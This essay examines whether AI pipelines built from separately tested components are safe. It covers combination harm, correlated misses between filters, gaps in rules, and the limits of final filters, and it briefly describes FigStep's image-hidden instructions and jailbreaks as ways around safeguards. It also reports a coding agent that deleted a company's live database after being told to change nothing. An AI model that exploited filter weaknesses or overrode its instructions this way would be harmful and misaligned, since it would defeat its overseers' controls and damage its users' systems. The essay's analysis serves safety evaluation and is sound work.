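# Whether individually safe AI components yield safe pipelines when chained together

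## What an AI pipeline is and how harm can pass through it

An AI pipeline is a set of connected software components in which the output of one becomes the input of another. A component is any part that someone can test alone, such as a text model, an image model, a search tool or a filter. Many AI products that look like a single program are pipelines. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot. One organisation supplies the language model, another hosts it, a developer adds safety filters and company knowledge, and the customer's use then personalises the answers.

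Researchers also call an AI pipeline a "compound AI system". The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces the term to a Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research post about how better performance increasingly came from combining language models with other parts rather than from one model working alone. According to another survey, *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), people often use the term interchangeably with "language model pipelines" and "multi-agent systems".

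A check is a component that exists only to stop harmful material. It can be a list of banned words, a classifier (a model that sorts material into categories such as "violent" and "not violent") or a general-purpose model instructed to act as a judge. The final filter is the last check before a result reaches people. Automated moderation is software that decides, without a person, whether a platform removes, limits, labels or keeps a piece of content.

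Where one component ends and the next begins depends on how much of the system an observer can see. Neumann and Singh point out that a content-moderation service may look like a single component to an outside auditor, while someone with inside access can see a model, filters that process the model's output, review queues and layers of customisation. The claim that every component passed its test therefore means little without a list of the components.

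### An invented example

Suppose somebody wants to publish videos for small children without drawing or recording anything. A text model writes a cheerful script, an image model draws a scene for each line, and a voice model reads the script aloud. The companies that provide the text and image models each filter their own model's output. A small program combines the sound and pictures into a video and uploads it to a platform, where a classifier scans it. If the classifier finds no problem, the video goes live. Viewers can report it, and their reports go to a queue for review.

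The platform's classifier is the last filter before anyone watches the video. The queue can help only after someone has watched it, and most of this audience is too young to file a report.

*AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a real production line of this kind, with the same script, image and voice models, plus a music generator and a program that publishes automatically. One account had uploaded more than 4,000 road-safety videos for children in about a year. *AI 'Slop' Is Flooding Children's Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a channel that averaged about 50 new videos a day. Nobody is likely to watch that many carefully before publishing them, so stopping harm falls mostly to software.

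That software often works on several streams at once. The *Sora 2 System Card* lists the user's prompt, video frames, an audio transcript and a written description of the scene among the inputs to the safety models for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator.

### What "safe" means for a component and for a pipeline

A component is safe, as the term is used here, if it passed a test on its own inputs and outputs. Such a test has a fixed set of inputs, a definition of a bad output and a pass mark. For the text model in the example, testers might send a thousand requests, some for violent stories, and count the harmful scripts it returns. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, uses tests of this kind as its first layer, in which testers evaluate prompts, document retrieval, the choice of tools and the safety classifiers each in isolation. One reason is that an average score for the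 whole pipeline can hide a fault in one prompt, whereas a fault found in a single component is easy to locate and fix.

A pipeline is safe if its output does not harm people when it is used. This depends on the audience and the setting, which component tests usually leave out. A picture of cleaning fluid with a confusing caption is dangerous to a four-year-old but only a nuisance to an adult. The direct way to judge a pipeline is to look at its output and who receives it. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, described one such method at a Brookings event (2026). Parents of toddlers send her laboratory links to the YouTube videos their children watched, and the researchers watch the videos and code them for quality. They can do this without knowing which models made a video or which filters it passed.

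McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) draw a similar contrast in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which they call "downstream" safety. They use "upstream" safety for work on the most advanced AI models, which typically looks at factors beyond any specific application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

An end-to-end test falls between a component test and a study of real use. Testers feed prompts into a pipeline and grade the final output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports such a test of a product in which a language model screens each request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, the monitor, then checks the input text and images and the finished picture. OpenAI ran prompts written to produce forbidden images. With the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts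 ended in a harmless picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in a forbidden picture that the user would have seen.

How much the checks contributed depended on the subject. They blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content, while 87.7% of the prompts for hateful content produced a harmless picture without any block. The share of forbidden pictures that got through was similar, at 0.52% and 0.36% respectively. A pipeline can apparently score well even when some of its components contribute little. The figures come from a fixed set of hostile prompts, and OpenAI warns that they do not show how often such prompts arise in ordinary traffic. For the maker of the children's video, OpenAI's whole system is also just one component, and OpenAI's test of the picture cannot cover a script that another company's model adds to it.

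Some engineers object to calling a component "safe" at all. The textbook chapter *Safety* treats safety as a property of systems only, because software by itself cannot hurt anyone. In its terms, a component can be reliable, meaning that it performs as specified and seldom makes mistakes. The essay *AI safety is sometimes a model property* defends a looser usage, arguing that some safety measures make sense at the model level. If "safe component" means only "a component that passed its test", both sides can still ask what follows for a pipeline when every component in it has passed.

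### Three routes by which harm passes

**Combination harm** is harm present in the joined result but in none of the pieces taken alone. In the children's video, the script has the line "pour a glass of the blue one", and the image model draws a kitchen shelf where the only blue thing is a bottle of window cleaner. The text filter passes the line because it only mentions pouring a drink, and the image filter passes the picture because it only shows a tidy shelf. The voice model reads the line exactly as written, so the child hears an instruction to drink window cleaner.

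In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) reduces the pattern to two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden outcome, f, and a rule that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. A component with only one of the capabilities can never reach f, but combining the two produces it. In the video, u₁ is the instruction to drink the blue one and u₂ is the picture that identifies the blue one as a cleaning product. Examining either one alone, however carefully, would not reveal the other.

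Harm can also arise from a series of images, or from a message combined with other data. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) study sets of images that each comply with a platform's guidelines when viewed alone. In one example, images of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down suggest a suicide by overdose when viewed in sequence. Neumann and Singh describe a workplace chatbot to which an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental-health crisis, and the employer receives a formal report, although the employee was only experiencing ordinary stress.

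Not every harm that involves two media is combination harm. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) writes $S_tS_i \to U$ when safe text and a safe image produce an unsafe result, as in the window cleaner example, and $S_tU_i \to U$ when the text is safe but the image is *unsafe*. FigStep, a test that hides harmful instructions inside a picture and adds an innocent-looking request, is the second type. A good enough check on the picture alone could stop it, so a model's failure on FigStep is not evidence of combination harm.

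A **shared miss** is harm that several checks were each meant to stop but all let through. Suppose the video contains a scene in which one cartoon bear beats another with a hammer until it bleeds. The platform's rules and the image company's rules both forbid this, and the violence is clear without the script, so the image filter and the classifier should both have caught it. Both had passed their tests, but passing almost never requires a perfect score. Perhaps both missed the scene because they learned from examples in which content with soft colours and round faces was nearly always harmless.

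A **rule gap** opens where no component's rules forbid the harm, or where no component is responsible for it. Suppose a cartoon shows animals locking a crying kitten out in the rain and laughing at it while a cheerful song plays. If a classifier's rules cover only things like blood, weapons and nudity, it will let the scene through even when it applies them perfectly. A gap can also open between two parties, as when a platform leaves the quality of lessons to creators and a creator leaves it to the text model. YouTube's disclosure rule has a gap too. Sullivan reports that creators must disclose AI-generated content when it "seems realistic". The rule leaves out cartoons, which seem to make up most of what reaches children.

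Real videos are not always so easy to classify. Sullivan describes a cheerful song about riding in a car, over pictures of cartoon children who sit in the front row without seatbelts and later walk down the middle of a road with cars behind them. It resembles the window-cleaner scene, but its pictures would teach the wrong lesson even with the sound off. The case is a rule gap if no rule covered seatbelts in cartoons, and a failure of the checks if one did. The count also depends on how one divides the pipeline. When a single model produces picture and sound together, the window-cleaner scene is one component's bad output rather than a combination of two components' outputs, and that component's own test could have included it.

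### Counting misses and false alarms

If the platform's classifier lets through 10 of 100 harmful videos, its miss rate is 10%. If it stops 3 of 100 harmless videos, perhaps because a cartoon doctor is holding a syringe, those 3 are false alarms.

Suppose the image filter also misses 10 of the same 100 harmful videos. These two miss rates don't determine the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful videos that get past every check. If both checks miss the same 10 videos, the joint miss rate is 10% and the second check adds nothing. If they miss entirely different videos, it is zero. If their misses are unrelated, the expected rate is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Measuring the joint miss rate requires running both checks on the same videos.

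A miss rate also covers only the cases that testers included and labeled harmful. The kitten scene breaks no rule, so testers working from the rules would label it harmless and count blocking it as a false alarm. The window-cleaner scene would not appear in a test of the text filter, because that test contains no pictures.

Checks that miss fewer harmful items tend to raise more false alarms. Lv and colleagues tested several checks on 287 sets of images that were harmful only in combination and 287 harmless sets. OpenAI's moderation service, which received each set as one joined picture, missed 240 of the harmful sets and stopped 10 of the harmless ones. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, missed only 40 but stopped 54 harmless sets. Which check is better depends on how much harm a miss does and how much a false alarm does, and the two affect different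 people. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports complaints from people who make videos without showing their faces and say YouTube's action against low-quality AI videos penalises them too.

Inspecting pieces separately can produce false alarms as well as misses. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tests for false alarms with 428 harmless image-text pairs in which one piece may look unsafe alone. A pair may be harmless because, for instance, the context is plainly fictional.

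### The disputed claim

Suppose a pipeline has components 1 to *n*. Let *Aᵢ* mean that component *i* passed its own test, and let *P* mean that the harm the pipeline's results cause people in use stays below an agreed limit. *P* allows some harm because hardly any real system can be guaranteed never to cause an accident. The disputed claim is that *A₁*, *A₂*, … and *Aₙ* together imply *P*.

Safe components might always yield a safe pipeline. They might usually do so, with exceptions rare enough to accept, although "rare" then needs a unit. One bad video in ten thousand sounds rare, but a channel that publishes 50 a day would publish ten thousand in under seven months. Or safe components might yield a safe pipeline only under certain conditions, which someone would have to state and be able to verify without watching every video.

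One position is that checking components separately is enough in practice, because good components behind several good checks leave too little harm to matter. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) states the strongest form of the opposing position, that safety exists only for the whole system of software, people and institutions in its context of use. A third position is that components can be joined safely if each has a guarantee about its output, given stated assumptions about its input, and each guarantee meets the assumptions of the next component.

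## The case for checking each component separately

Developers and safety engineers argue that if each component passes a good test, and several good checks screen the models' output before it reaches the audience, too little harm remains to justify testing every pipeline as a whole. Few people would go further and argue that tested components can never combine into something harmful.

### Too many combinations to test

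One practical reason to check components separately is that testing every combination takes much longer. If a pipeline can include or leave out any of a company's *n* components, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is 1,024 for ten components and 1,048,576 for twenty. At one hour per test, testing twenty components separately takes twenty hours, while testing every combination takes about 120 years.

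Most of those combinations are useless, such as a pipeline of six voice models and nothing else, but counting only realistic pipelines leads to the same difficulty. Suppose the maker of the children's videos can choose among five text models, five image models, five voice models and five music generators. Those 20 components make 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 pipelines. If one company releases a new version of its text model, only that component needs a new test, but it could appear in 125 pipelines. The company can hardly test them all, and it usually doesn't know who will use its model or which other models they will connect it to.

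The argument is much weaker for someone who runs a single pipeline, such as the maker of the videos, who has one combination to test rather than 625. Suppliers test components separately because there are too many combinations to test, but that is no reason for the person who joins the components to skip testing the whole pipeline.

Developers already reuse test results. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new version of a model needs a fresh assessment of its dangerous capabilities only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that not every release needs its own. Both documents deal with the most severe risks, such as help with making weapons, and neither treats a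 model's result as an assessment of the products other people build with it. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, while other forums separately review the applications that use them.

### Multiplying the miss rates

The argument from probability starts with checks that are individually mediocre. If *k* checks have miss rates *m₁*, *m₂*, … *mₖ*, and they miss independently, the joint miss rate *M* is the product:

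$$M = m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_k$$

If 1,000 harmful videos go through three checks in sequence, and each check misses 10% of those it receives, the first lets through 100, the second 10, and the third 1, for a joint miss rate of 0.1%.

The second step assumes that the two checks are independent. The 100 videos that reach the second check are not a random sample of harmful videos, because the first check missed all of them. If the checks are independent, the second check still misses 10% of them.

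If checks fail independently, none of them needs to be nearly perfect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail in the same cases.

Some developers try to design layers that fail independently. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, multiplies the probabilities that an attack gets past each layer to estimate the chance that it gets past them all. The layers examine different things, including patterns in the wording, the meaning of a message, how the conversation develops and whether several models agree. *CivicShield* acknowledges that the layers that rely on meaning are likely to miss some of the same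 attacks.

A moderate amount of overlap doesn't ruin the argument. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact joint miss rate for two checks tested on the same cases:

$$M = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. At ρ = 0, the second term is zero and the joint miss rate is the product of the two individual rates. If each check misses 10% and the correlation is 0.3, the joint miss rate is 3.7%. That is almost four times the 1% expected under independence, but still much lower than the 10% for one check alone. The second check helps whenever it stops anything that the first let through.

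Overlap in what the checks miss matters more when a developer adds checks to reach very low miss rates. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on accident prevention at the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, adds a separate term for a "common cause" that disables two barriers at once. If *q* is the probability of the common cause, and *m₁* and *m₂* are the barriers' failure rates without it, the probability that both fail is roughly *q* + (1 − *q*)*m₁m₂*. Similarly, suppose 1% of harmful videos have a feature that defeats all three checks, and each check independently misses 10% of the rest. The joint miss rate is then about 1.1%, instead of the 0.1% expected if all misses were independent, and adding more checks with the same weakness would not bring it below 1%.

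Engineers make barriers less likely to fail from a common cause by choosing ones that rely on different measurements, technologies or power sources. A rough equivalent for videos would be one check that looks at the frames and another that searches the transcript for banned words. But *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* points out that even a fully independent barrier can fail too often or act too late. The queue of viewers' reports in the children's pipeline, for example, acts too late.

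### Swiss cheese and the laboratories' commitments

Safety engineers often explain layered protection with the "Swiss cheese" model, which Dung and Mai take from the psychologist James Reason. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The wider strategy, "defence in depth", is to have several protections so that safety survives the failure of some. In a real cheese, neighbouring slices share most of their holes because a bubble is usually thicker than a slice, so aligned holes are less a matter of bad luck than the model suggests.

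*Deep Ignorance* (2025) calls defence in depth a "ubiquitous principle in safety engineering" and reports an experiment that combined two layers. The first filtered dangerous material out of a language model's training data, and the second, circuit-breaking, disrupted the model's internal processing when it turned to a dangerous subject. Adding circuit-breaking to models trained on the filtered data made them more robust to attacks that place a few examples in the prompt, with comparable performance on other tests. Both layers were inside a single model, so the result supports layering in general more than it supports claims about chains of separate products.

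The leading AI companies name layered defence as a principle. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* credits the idea to fields such as aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, and describes layering defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the defences for a recent model: training the model to refuse, classifiers in the surrounding system, and offline detection of misuse.

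Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the phrase "defense in depth" for safety mechanisms that are imperfect alone but together make the model "very difficult to misuse". Anthropic (2026) still publishes an earlier plan, from October 2024, with four layers, each meant to catch misuse that got past the one before. The layers are, in order, access controls, classifiers that scan prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards.

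Google calls its AI security framework a "defense-in-depth approach" that covers data, infrastructure, models and applications. Google also uses safety filters outside the model as "additional layers of protection". Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind's 2025 outline of its technical safety work appeals explicitly to defence in depth against misuse.

All three companies claim to reduce risk, but none claims to prove safety. OpenAI writes that stacking layers will "reduce the odds" that a failure slips through. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In its policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic writes that it "cannot make guarantees" when attackers keep adapting. Google asks only whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

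These companies also do not rely on component tests alone. OpenAI writes, "We test components individually as well as end-to-end." Each company chooses most of the layers it describes, so it can look for gaps between them. The maker of the children's videos relies on filters from several companies, none of which chose its filter to compensate for the others' weaknesses.

### The final filter

Another argument doesn't require multiplication. If the final filter blocks every harmful result regardless of what it receives, the pipeline is safe no matter how the earlier components behave.

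The logic is valid. People see only results that the filter lets through, so if it blocks every harmful result, nothing they see is harmful. This holds even if the text and image models are untested, badly made or hostile, provided that nothing can reach the audience without passing through the filter.

Engineers build machines on the same principle, often called "doer/checker". The doer performs the complicated task, and the checker monitors it and intervenes if it leaves its safe limits. According to a 2023 lecture at Brown University, the checker must meet a higher safety standard than the doer, and engineers must be confident that neither its detection nor its emergency response will fail. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies a similar division to robots. An intelligent control system handles routine operation, while a separate safety system oversees it with functions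 that engineers can verify formally, by mathematical proof.

A sufficient checker would also solve the problem of too many combinations. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) sets out the goal of a standard for drone monitors that the US Federal Aviation Administration would accept as sufficient, so that manufacturers could change a drone's complex software without recertifying the whole aircraft. The monitor could watch for inputs that the software is known to handle badly, for outputs beyond set limits, or directly for violations in the aircraft's state.

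Many AI products check output after generating it, as OpenAI does with a monitor for finished pictures. For Sora 2, OpenAI combines a similar reasoning model with classifiers for child sexual abuse material, and both can block a finished video.

This argument makes the pipeline's safety depend entirely on one component, the final filter. Strictly speaking, it doesn't support checking *each* component, because the proof doesn't use the tests of the earlier ones. It also partly supports testing the whole pipeline. To show that the filter blocks every harmful result, testers must try it on finished results, including videos whose script and pictures are harmless on their own, which is already close to an end-to-end test.

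If the filter misses any harmful videos, the earlier components affect how many reach children. Suppose 1% of 10,000 videos are harmful and the filter misses 5% of the harmful ones. Five harmful videos reach children. If a new image model raises the harmful share to 10%, that number rises to 50, even with the same filter. The filter's miss rate could also change, because the new model might produce kinds of harm that were rare in the filter's test.

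A filter that blocks everything would also satisfy the premise but be useless, so a defender of this argument has to limit false alarms too. Anthropic describes this trade-off in its cybersecurity classifiers, which deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

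The more exact a filter's rule is, the closer the filter can come to blocking everything it is meant to block. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, contrasts a list of forbidden words, which an ordinary program can apply the same way every time, with the rule "Prevent hateful speech", which needs a model's judgement and carries no guarantee. She also discusses a coding agent that deleted a company's live database after being clearly told to change nothing. In her view, the company should have relied on access controls, which would have blocked the command, instead of a request in plain language. A rule against deleting a database is much more exact than a rule against anything "harmful to a four-year-old", because a delete command is easy to recognise.

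### What the position needs

The case for checking components separately can hold even if the components are imperfect and harmless pieces sometimes combine into harm, provided the final filter catches enough of that harm. It also doesn't depend on understanding how the models work inside, because miss rates can be measured by counting misses.

The case for separate checks requires them to miss flaws independently, or nearly so. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that defence in depth relies on this independence. It warns that when similar AI models write, defend and test software, a flaw one model overlooks is likely to escape the others as well. Whether real checks overlap this much in what they miss has to be measured, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) attempts this for checks on the actions of AI agents.

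The multiplication also has to leave out checks that could not have caught the harm in question. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes layers of defence as complementary, each aimed at a different kind of failure. That is a good reason to have them all, but it means their average miss rates cannot simply be multiplied. For the video that tells a child to drink window cleaner, the text filter and the image filter each have a miss rate of 100%, because neither receives both the script and the picture. The joint miss rate is 100% × 100% × *m*, where *m* is the final filter's miss rate for videos of this kind. The position therefore depends on a final filter that can recognise combination harm in the finished result.

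Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that the rules cover the harm. The crying kitten cartoon gets through because of a gap in the rules, so a second and a third check with the same rules would pass it too, and all three could still have a measured miss rate of zero.

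## The case that only the whole system can be called safe

Safety engineers distrusted component tests long before anyone connected a text model to an image model. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that serious accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. If so, some accidents would still happen however much the parts improved, even if every check had a lower miss rate.

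### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) discusses the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to switch off the descent engines when it received a signal from the landing legs. The legs probably produced that signal too early, as they unfolded high above the ground, and the software switched off the engines. The software met its requirements, but the designers had overlooked how unfolding the legs would affect it.

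The book calls this a "component interaction accident", as opposed to a "component failure accident", in which something breaks. By the book's definition, a component fails only if it doesn't do what its requirements describe. A component with the wrong requirements can therefore cause an accident without failing, and it will pass a test against those requirements.

Leveson concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The lander shows why it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because engineers can design a machine to stop harmlessly when a part breaks, and operators sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that turns out to be dangerous. *Unsafe at any AUC* places more value on component tests, treating them as necessary for responsible design even though they don't establish safety. The two views are compatible, because a perfect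 final filter would make a pipeline safe even with an erratic image model, but designers can't count on having one and so still need to test the components.

Extra safeguards can introduce new errors. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), describes flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its computer control system. Every software problem in the tests came from the program that managed the two versions, which engineers had added to protect against software errors. The much simpler control software worked perfectly. Multiplying miss rates leaves out the errors that safeguards introduce. In the children's pipeline, a filter that deletes one flagged picture could shift every later line of the script onto the wrong scene.

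In Leveson's tradition, people and organisations are part of the system. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The first officer had left the deck early to keep to the schedule, and the captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light. The ship's speed, the shallow water and a car deck with no dividers to hold back a flood also contributed; a sister ship had once crossed safely from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour and the schedule did not know how their decisions interacted.

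In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. One of his examples is a model that predicts crime. Its developers can test its output for bias and correct it. But if police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next version. The bias comes from how people use the model, so testing the model alone cannot prevent it.

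*Unsafe at any AUC* describes safety as "emergent", meaning that it is easier to describe for the whole system than for its parts. The paper also criticises the habit of multiplying small failure probabilities, often supplied by a component's own manufacturer, and then ignoring the risk because the result is tiny. It does not accept that using one very large model avoids the problem of interaction, because calling such a model a single component hides the many data sources, inputs and human decisions that shape its behaviour.

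Accident histories are good evidence that this kind of failure happens, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because investigators write reports about a ferry that capsizes and not about the thousands of crossings on which equally scattered decisions did no harm.

It is also unclear where "the whole system" ends. The platform that shows the children's videos is part of a larger system that includes parents, tablets and older siblings. Leveson's reasoning about components applies to the platform too, so good test results for the platform prove nothing about that larger system. Dobbe suggests drawing the boundary to include the conditions for an accident over which the designers have some control, and leaving the rest to institutions such as regulators. This is workable, but it puts the boundary in different places for different designers, because the image company controls little beyond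 its picture, while the maker of the videos controls how script, picture and voice fit together.

### Spera's theorem

Spera turns the argument into a theorem that a reader can check in a few minutes. It needs some definitions.

A *capability* is something a component can do, such as search for flights, and a *capability set* lists what a component or group of components can do. A *rule* has capabilities as its preconditions and results, and it fires only when all its preconditions are present. The *closure* of a capability set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything reachable from *A* by repeatedly firing every rule whose preconditions are present and adding the results, until nothing new appears. Someone must also specify which capabilities are *forbidden*. *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains none of them.

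Spera illustrates closure with a travel assistant that has twelve capabilities. Reading the customer's request unlocks a flight search, a hotel search and a visa check. The two searches and the customer's profile together unlock price comparison, which leads to bookings, insurance and an itinerary. An assistant that starts with only the request reader can reach four capabilities, including the reader itself. One that starts with only the profile can reach nothing further, while one that starts with both can reach all twelve. If the customer has forbidden the assistant to book a flight, each component is safe alone, but the pair is unsafe because together they make flight booking reachable.

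The theorem states that there can be two safe sets whose union is unsafe. Its proof takes the pattern behind the window-cleaner video, in which *u₁* and *u₂* together produce the forbidden *f*, and works out the closures with that as the only rule:

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}$$

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}$$

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

The first two closures contain nothing forbidden and the third contains *f*, which completes the proof.

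The failure cannot occur if every rule has a single precondition, so testing each component would then be enough. Suppose components *A* and *B* together reach *f* under such rules. The rule that produced *f* had one precondition, which was either present at the start or produced by another such rule, so the chain leads back to a single starting capability. Whichever component had that capability could have reached *f* alone and was therefore unsafe.

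A safe set of capabilities stays safe when one is removed. Removal can stop rules from firing but cannot make a new one fire, so the closure of the smaller set lies inside the closure of the larger one, which contains nothing forbidden. Merging two safe sets can produce an unsafe one, because a rule may have one precondition in each set and fire only once they are combined.

### What the theorem leaves open

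In Spera's framework, removing a component from a safe set always leaves it safe, because capabilities only add to what is reachable and none of them can block another. But a real pipeline that is safe only because of its final filter becomes unsafe when the filter is removed, so the framework cannot represent such a filter as a component. A modeller could represent it by deleting the rule that leads to *f*, but that assumes the filter works, which is what a test has to establish. The theorem therefore does not refute the argument that a good enough final filter makes a pipeline safe.

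The theorem also shows only that harm is possible, not how likely it is. Almost any text model can write "pour a glass of the blue one", and almost any image model can draw a bottle of window cleaner. By Spera's definition, the two models are unsafe together even if that line and that picture appear together in only one of a billion videos. The disputed claim about pipelines requires only that harm stay below an agreed limit. The theorem rules out a guarantee that safe components never combine to cause harm, but it gives no reason to think they often do. Spera separately counts how many real sequences of tool calls contain joint preconditions, but these are not harmful in themselves, and even a hotel booking has one.

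Somebody also has to write the list of forbidden outcomes. If the list omits laughing at a distressed animal, the components that make the crying kitten cartoon count as safe together. The rules have the same problem, because nobody has a list of all the dangerous combinations of sentences and pictures, whereas a programmer can look up which tools a flight booking needs.

Spera goes too far in writing that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". If developers train the text model to always name the drink, the line becomes "pour a glass of blueberry juice", *u₁* disappears, and the picture of window cleaner does no harm. But the claim is partly right, because an ordinary component test gives the developers no reason to make that change. "Pour a glass of the blue one" is harmless in a script with no pictures, and a rule strict enough to exclude it would also exclude many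 lines that never cause harm.

Some of the surrounding mathematics is wrong. Spera claims that the number of reachable capabilities is "submodular", or has diminishing returns, which means that adding a capability to a set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one. The three-capability example refutes this, because adding *u₂* gains one capability (*u₂* itself) when starting from nothing but two (*u₂* and *f*) when starting from *u₁*. The gap is larger in the travel assistant, where adding the customer's profile gains one capability when starting from nothing and eight when the request reader is already there. The paper also gives a guarantee for a method that repeatedly adds the capability with the largest immediate gain, but the proof assumes diminishing returns and therefore fails.

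A "minimal unsafe set" is an unsafe set of capabilities that would become safe if it lost any one of them. Spera also states that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method for doing it. But one can check the definition quickly by computing the closure of the full set, then computing it again with each capability left out in turn. For a set of ten capabilities that takes eleven calculations, and the paper's own algorithm does each of them quickly. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take a very long time, because there may be enormously many.

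The main theorem depends on neither claim. It is a case of *increasing* returns, since *u₁* and *u₂* reach more together than separately.

### Two older results, on secrets and on fairness

Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old and that computer-security researchers have studied it for decades. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) offers a security property that still holds when secure systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) explains, in a chapter that reprints some of McCullough's work, that an earlier definition did not hold when systems were connected.

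Under that definition, called "deducibility security", a system is secure if someone who sees only its public messages can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. For example, system A receives secret messages and sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable times. At some point it sends the public message "stop", then publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent so far is odd or even. A is secure because a listener who hears "odd" cannot tell whether the inputs or A's own messages made the total odd. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

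Now an engineer connects the two systems so that A's secret outputs and its "stop" go to B, and B's secret outputs go to A. Both count every secret message that passes between them. If three pass, both announce "odd". If one more secret message reaches A from outside, A counts four and announces "even", while B still announces "odd". Anyone who hears the two announcements differ knows that a secret input has arrived. Before the connection, A's secret outputs hid its secret inputs. Now B counts those outputs too, so comparing the two totals cancels them out.

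Connection does not always do this. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) prove a conjecture of McCullough's about "noninterference", a related property under which secret inputs do not affect what the public sees. The property survives connection as long as there is no feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends can return to it, even through other systems. They also give a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves the property. A and B have feedback because they send messages to each other. A one-way chain from script to picture to upload has none, but a pipeline has feedback if its filter returns rejected scripts to the text model for another attempt.

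McCullough's solution was a stricter property called "restrictiveness". Among other things, it requires a public input to have the same public effect whether or not a secret input came just before it. System B fails because one more secret message before "stop" changes "odd" to "even". Connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. This counts against the strongest form of the whole-system position because, at least for secrecy, a component can have a safety property that survives connection if its designers choose the right definition and meet it.

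Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, study a different property. They call a decision procedure fair if people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. Suppose a website has one advertising slot, and two advertisers, one for jobs and one for household goods, decide separately whether to bid for each visitor. If both bid, household goods wins. Ana and Ben are equally qualified, so the jobs advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.5. Ana is furnishing a flat and Ben is not, so the household advertiser bids for her with probability 0.8 and for him with probability 0.2. Both advertisers are fair by the standards of their own tasks. But a visitor sees the job advertisement only if the jobs advertiser bids and the other does not:

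$$\text{Ana: } (1-0.8)\times 0.5 = 0.1$$

$$\text{Ben: } (1-0.2)\times 0.5 = 0.4$$

Ben is four times as likely as Ana to see the job, although they are equally qualified. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two nontrivial tasks, and any rule for who wins the slot, there are procedures that are fair separately but unfair when they compete. This failure has also occurred in practice. They cite a field study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed harder for some groups' attention.

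The repair changes only how the website combines the two advertisers. The website first draws one of them at random, and only that one decides whether to advertise. If each is equally likely to be drawn, Ana and Ben each see the job ad with probability 0.25. However, the slot stays empty more often, 35% of the time for Ana instead of 10%.

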